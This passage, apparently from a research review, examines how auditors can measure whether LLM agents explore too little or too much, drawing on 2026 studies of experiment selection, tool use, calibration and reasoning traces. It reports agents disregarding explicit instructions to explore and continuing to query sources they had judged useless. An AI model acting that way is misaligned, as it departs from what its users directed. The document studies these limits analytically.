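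In scientific search, the optimal strategy can't practically be computed. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose experiments in batches, with total budgets of 30 to 100 experiments, on seven datasets from problems such as protein engineering and catalyst design. They compared the models with Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses its predictions and uncertainty to choose the next experiments. They explicitly say they don't claim that this method is optimal.

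No language-model setup beat the best statistical method on average, although the language models won on two of the seven datasets. This is weaker evidence of a shortfall than it seems, because the researchers picked the best statistical method separately for each dataset after seeing the results, so the benchmark average doesn't reflect any single method. An auditor would have to choose one method in advance and compare its average with the agent's. Even then, seven datasets are a small sample.

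By these standards, the simple rules that beat language models in tests by JafariRaviz and colleagues are better points of comparison, because the researchers fixed each rule in advance and also ran it on 50 random instances per task.

### Counting what an agent found

Some tests measure exploration without using reward. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed agents in three text-based worlds, for household tasks, science experiments and crafting, and gave them up to 100 steps to explore with no task to complete. The researchers listed in advance the locations, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should find, and scored each agent by the share it found. Agents trained only to complete tasks tended to stop early or keep returning to familiar places.

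Coverage can't show whether an agent explored too little or too much, because it counts every discovery equally, whether or not it would help with a later task, and includes no penalty for any of the 100 steps. An agent would score well even if it found the mug it was looking for and then went on to search every other cupboard.

Ye and colleagues also measured something closer to the value of information. They gave each agent's findings to the same second model, Qwen3-4B, and recorded how much more often it completed tasks with them than without. Because the second model was always the same, differences in this gain reflect how useful the findings were. To turn the gain into a shortfall, an auditor would still have to subtract what the agent gave up by taking the exploratory steps and specify how many tasks would follow.

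*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) puts a price on information. On 67 tasks, a learned policy gave agents access to an average of 4.39 out of seven information-gathering tools. The agents succeeded on 45 tasks, which was statistically indistinguishable from their success with all seven. An agent that paid for every tool would therefore have bought about 2.6 extra tools per task for no measurable benefit. A language model that was told the prices and chose its own tools did not manage this trade-off well. The check covers only one price level, but the learned policy is the kind of comparator needed to show that an agent over-explores.

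### Reading beliefs from statements and from choices

An agent may draw a different conclusion from the evidence than the one Bayes' rule gives. An auditor can ask the agent what it believed or infer its beliefs from its choices, but either method can mislead.

Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how likely it was to answer questions about obscure facts correctly. Its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. A correction fitted on separate questions reduced the gap to 3 points. They then gave the model the corrected figure before it decided whether to run a document search, which carried a penalty, and its average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. An auditor who infers the model's beliefs from its stated confidence should therefore first apply the same kind of correction.

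Akke and colleagues compared agents' statements with their actions on a much larger scale. A second language model read each reasoning trace and estimated how likely the agent thought it was that each option belonged to the best candidate. They also inferred the agent's beliefs from how often each option appeared in its next batch of experiments. Across 1,350 campaigns, the two measures had a correlation of 0.759, so the traces were a fairly good guide to which options the agent favoured.

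The agents' stated intentions were a poor guide to how they explored. The agents mentioned exploring in 92 per cent of traces. But among models without extra tools, a stronger stated intention to explore did not correlate with how rare or novel the chosen experiments were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. The models kept choosing candidates similar to those already in the prompt. These findings are compatible, because an agent can accurately report which candidates it thinks are good and still misjudge which experiment would teach it the most.

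The traces also allow a test of the beliefs themselves. A Bayesian agent can't predict the direction in which new evidence will move its beliefs, because if it could, it would already have moved them. Akke and colleagues had to correct the test for measurement noise, which makes even a rational agent appear to overreact. The models' beliefs failed this test, moving too far in response to new data. An auditor who applied Bayes' rule to the same record would therefore reach different beliefs from the agent's.

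Agents may also fail to act on judgments they have just stated. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) finds that tool-using agents rarely stop searching after judging the results useless. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when told it could answer without evidence, but it did so regardless of what it had found. When agents were told their budget, they stopped at the deadline. On several models, stating the budget led to at least as many correct answers as a rule that forced them to stop based on the evidence, so success rates alone couldn't show what the agents were responding to.

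Querying a poor source until the last permitted step isn't always a mistake. If queries carry no penalty and only the final answer counts, the agent loses nothing by doing so. An auditor can call this excessive only if each query carries a penalty.

The beliefs an auditor infers from people's choices depend on the decision rule and the kind of learning the auditor assumes. In two studies, Zhang and Yu fitted KG to the same choices by 451 people. When the model assumed a forgetful learner, the best-fitting prior had an average success rate of 0.38. When it assumed a learner who was unsure how generous the games were, the average was 0.11. The true average was 0.5. Both models fitted well, so the choices alone don't show what people believed at the start.

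A designer can make the agent's intentions easier to inspect. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization*, Almasi, Carbonati and Anahideh (2026) split an optimizer based on Llama-3.3-70B into two agents. A strategy agent states how much weight to give exploitation and three kinds of exploration, and a second agent picks the next point to test. On a smooth test function with 30 queries, the strategy agent mistook slow but steady progress for stagnation and shifted its weight towards exploration, which hurt performance. The recorded weights helped the researchers identify why performance suffered. An auditor would still have to check that the second agent's choices followed the stated weights.

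### Inability and unwillingness

A shortfall is the same size whether the agent couldn't explore well or could have but didn't. In the known-standard problem, an agent that can't recognize the value of a first pull and one that recognizes it but doesn't act on it both choose the known arm 1,000 times. Their records are identical, and both lose 47.8.

Experiments that change an agent's situation can provide some evidence of whether it explores poorly because it is unable or unwilling to do better. In tests by Sasso and colleagues, a small change in the prompt's wording made the models explore better, so they were evidently able to. But the improvement doesn't prove that they had been unwilling before, since they may have understood the task differently.

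In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, agents told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than agents that picked peers at random. In the biochemical tests, an explicit instruction to explore didn't change any measure of exploration. Either result could mean that the agents can't explore well or that they disregarded the instruction.

Akke and colleagues argue that the agents explored too little because they lacked the ability, which the paper calls a competence gap. When the agents were given a tool that estimated uncertainty, their choices became more exploratory and their stated intentions began to match their actions. Removing the list of past experiments from the prompt, so that the agents could learn from the data only through the tool, strengthened both effects. An agent avoiding exploration on purpose would have had little reason to change. The evidence isn't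 conclusive, because an agent that has only the tool's recommendations to go on will tend to explore as much as the tool recommends. Removing the list also didn't reliably improve performance, so more exploration didn't clearly mean a smaller shortfall.
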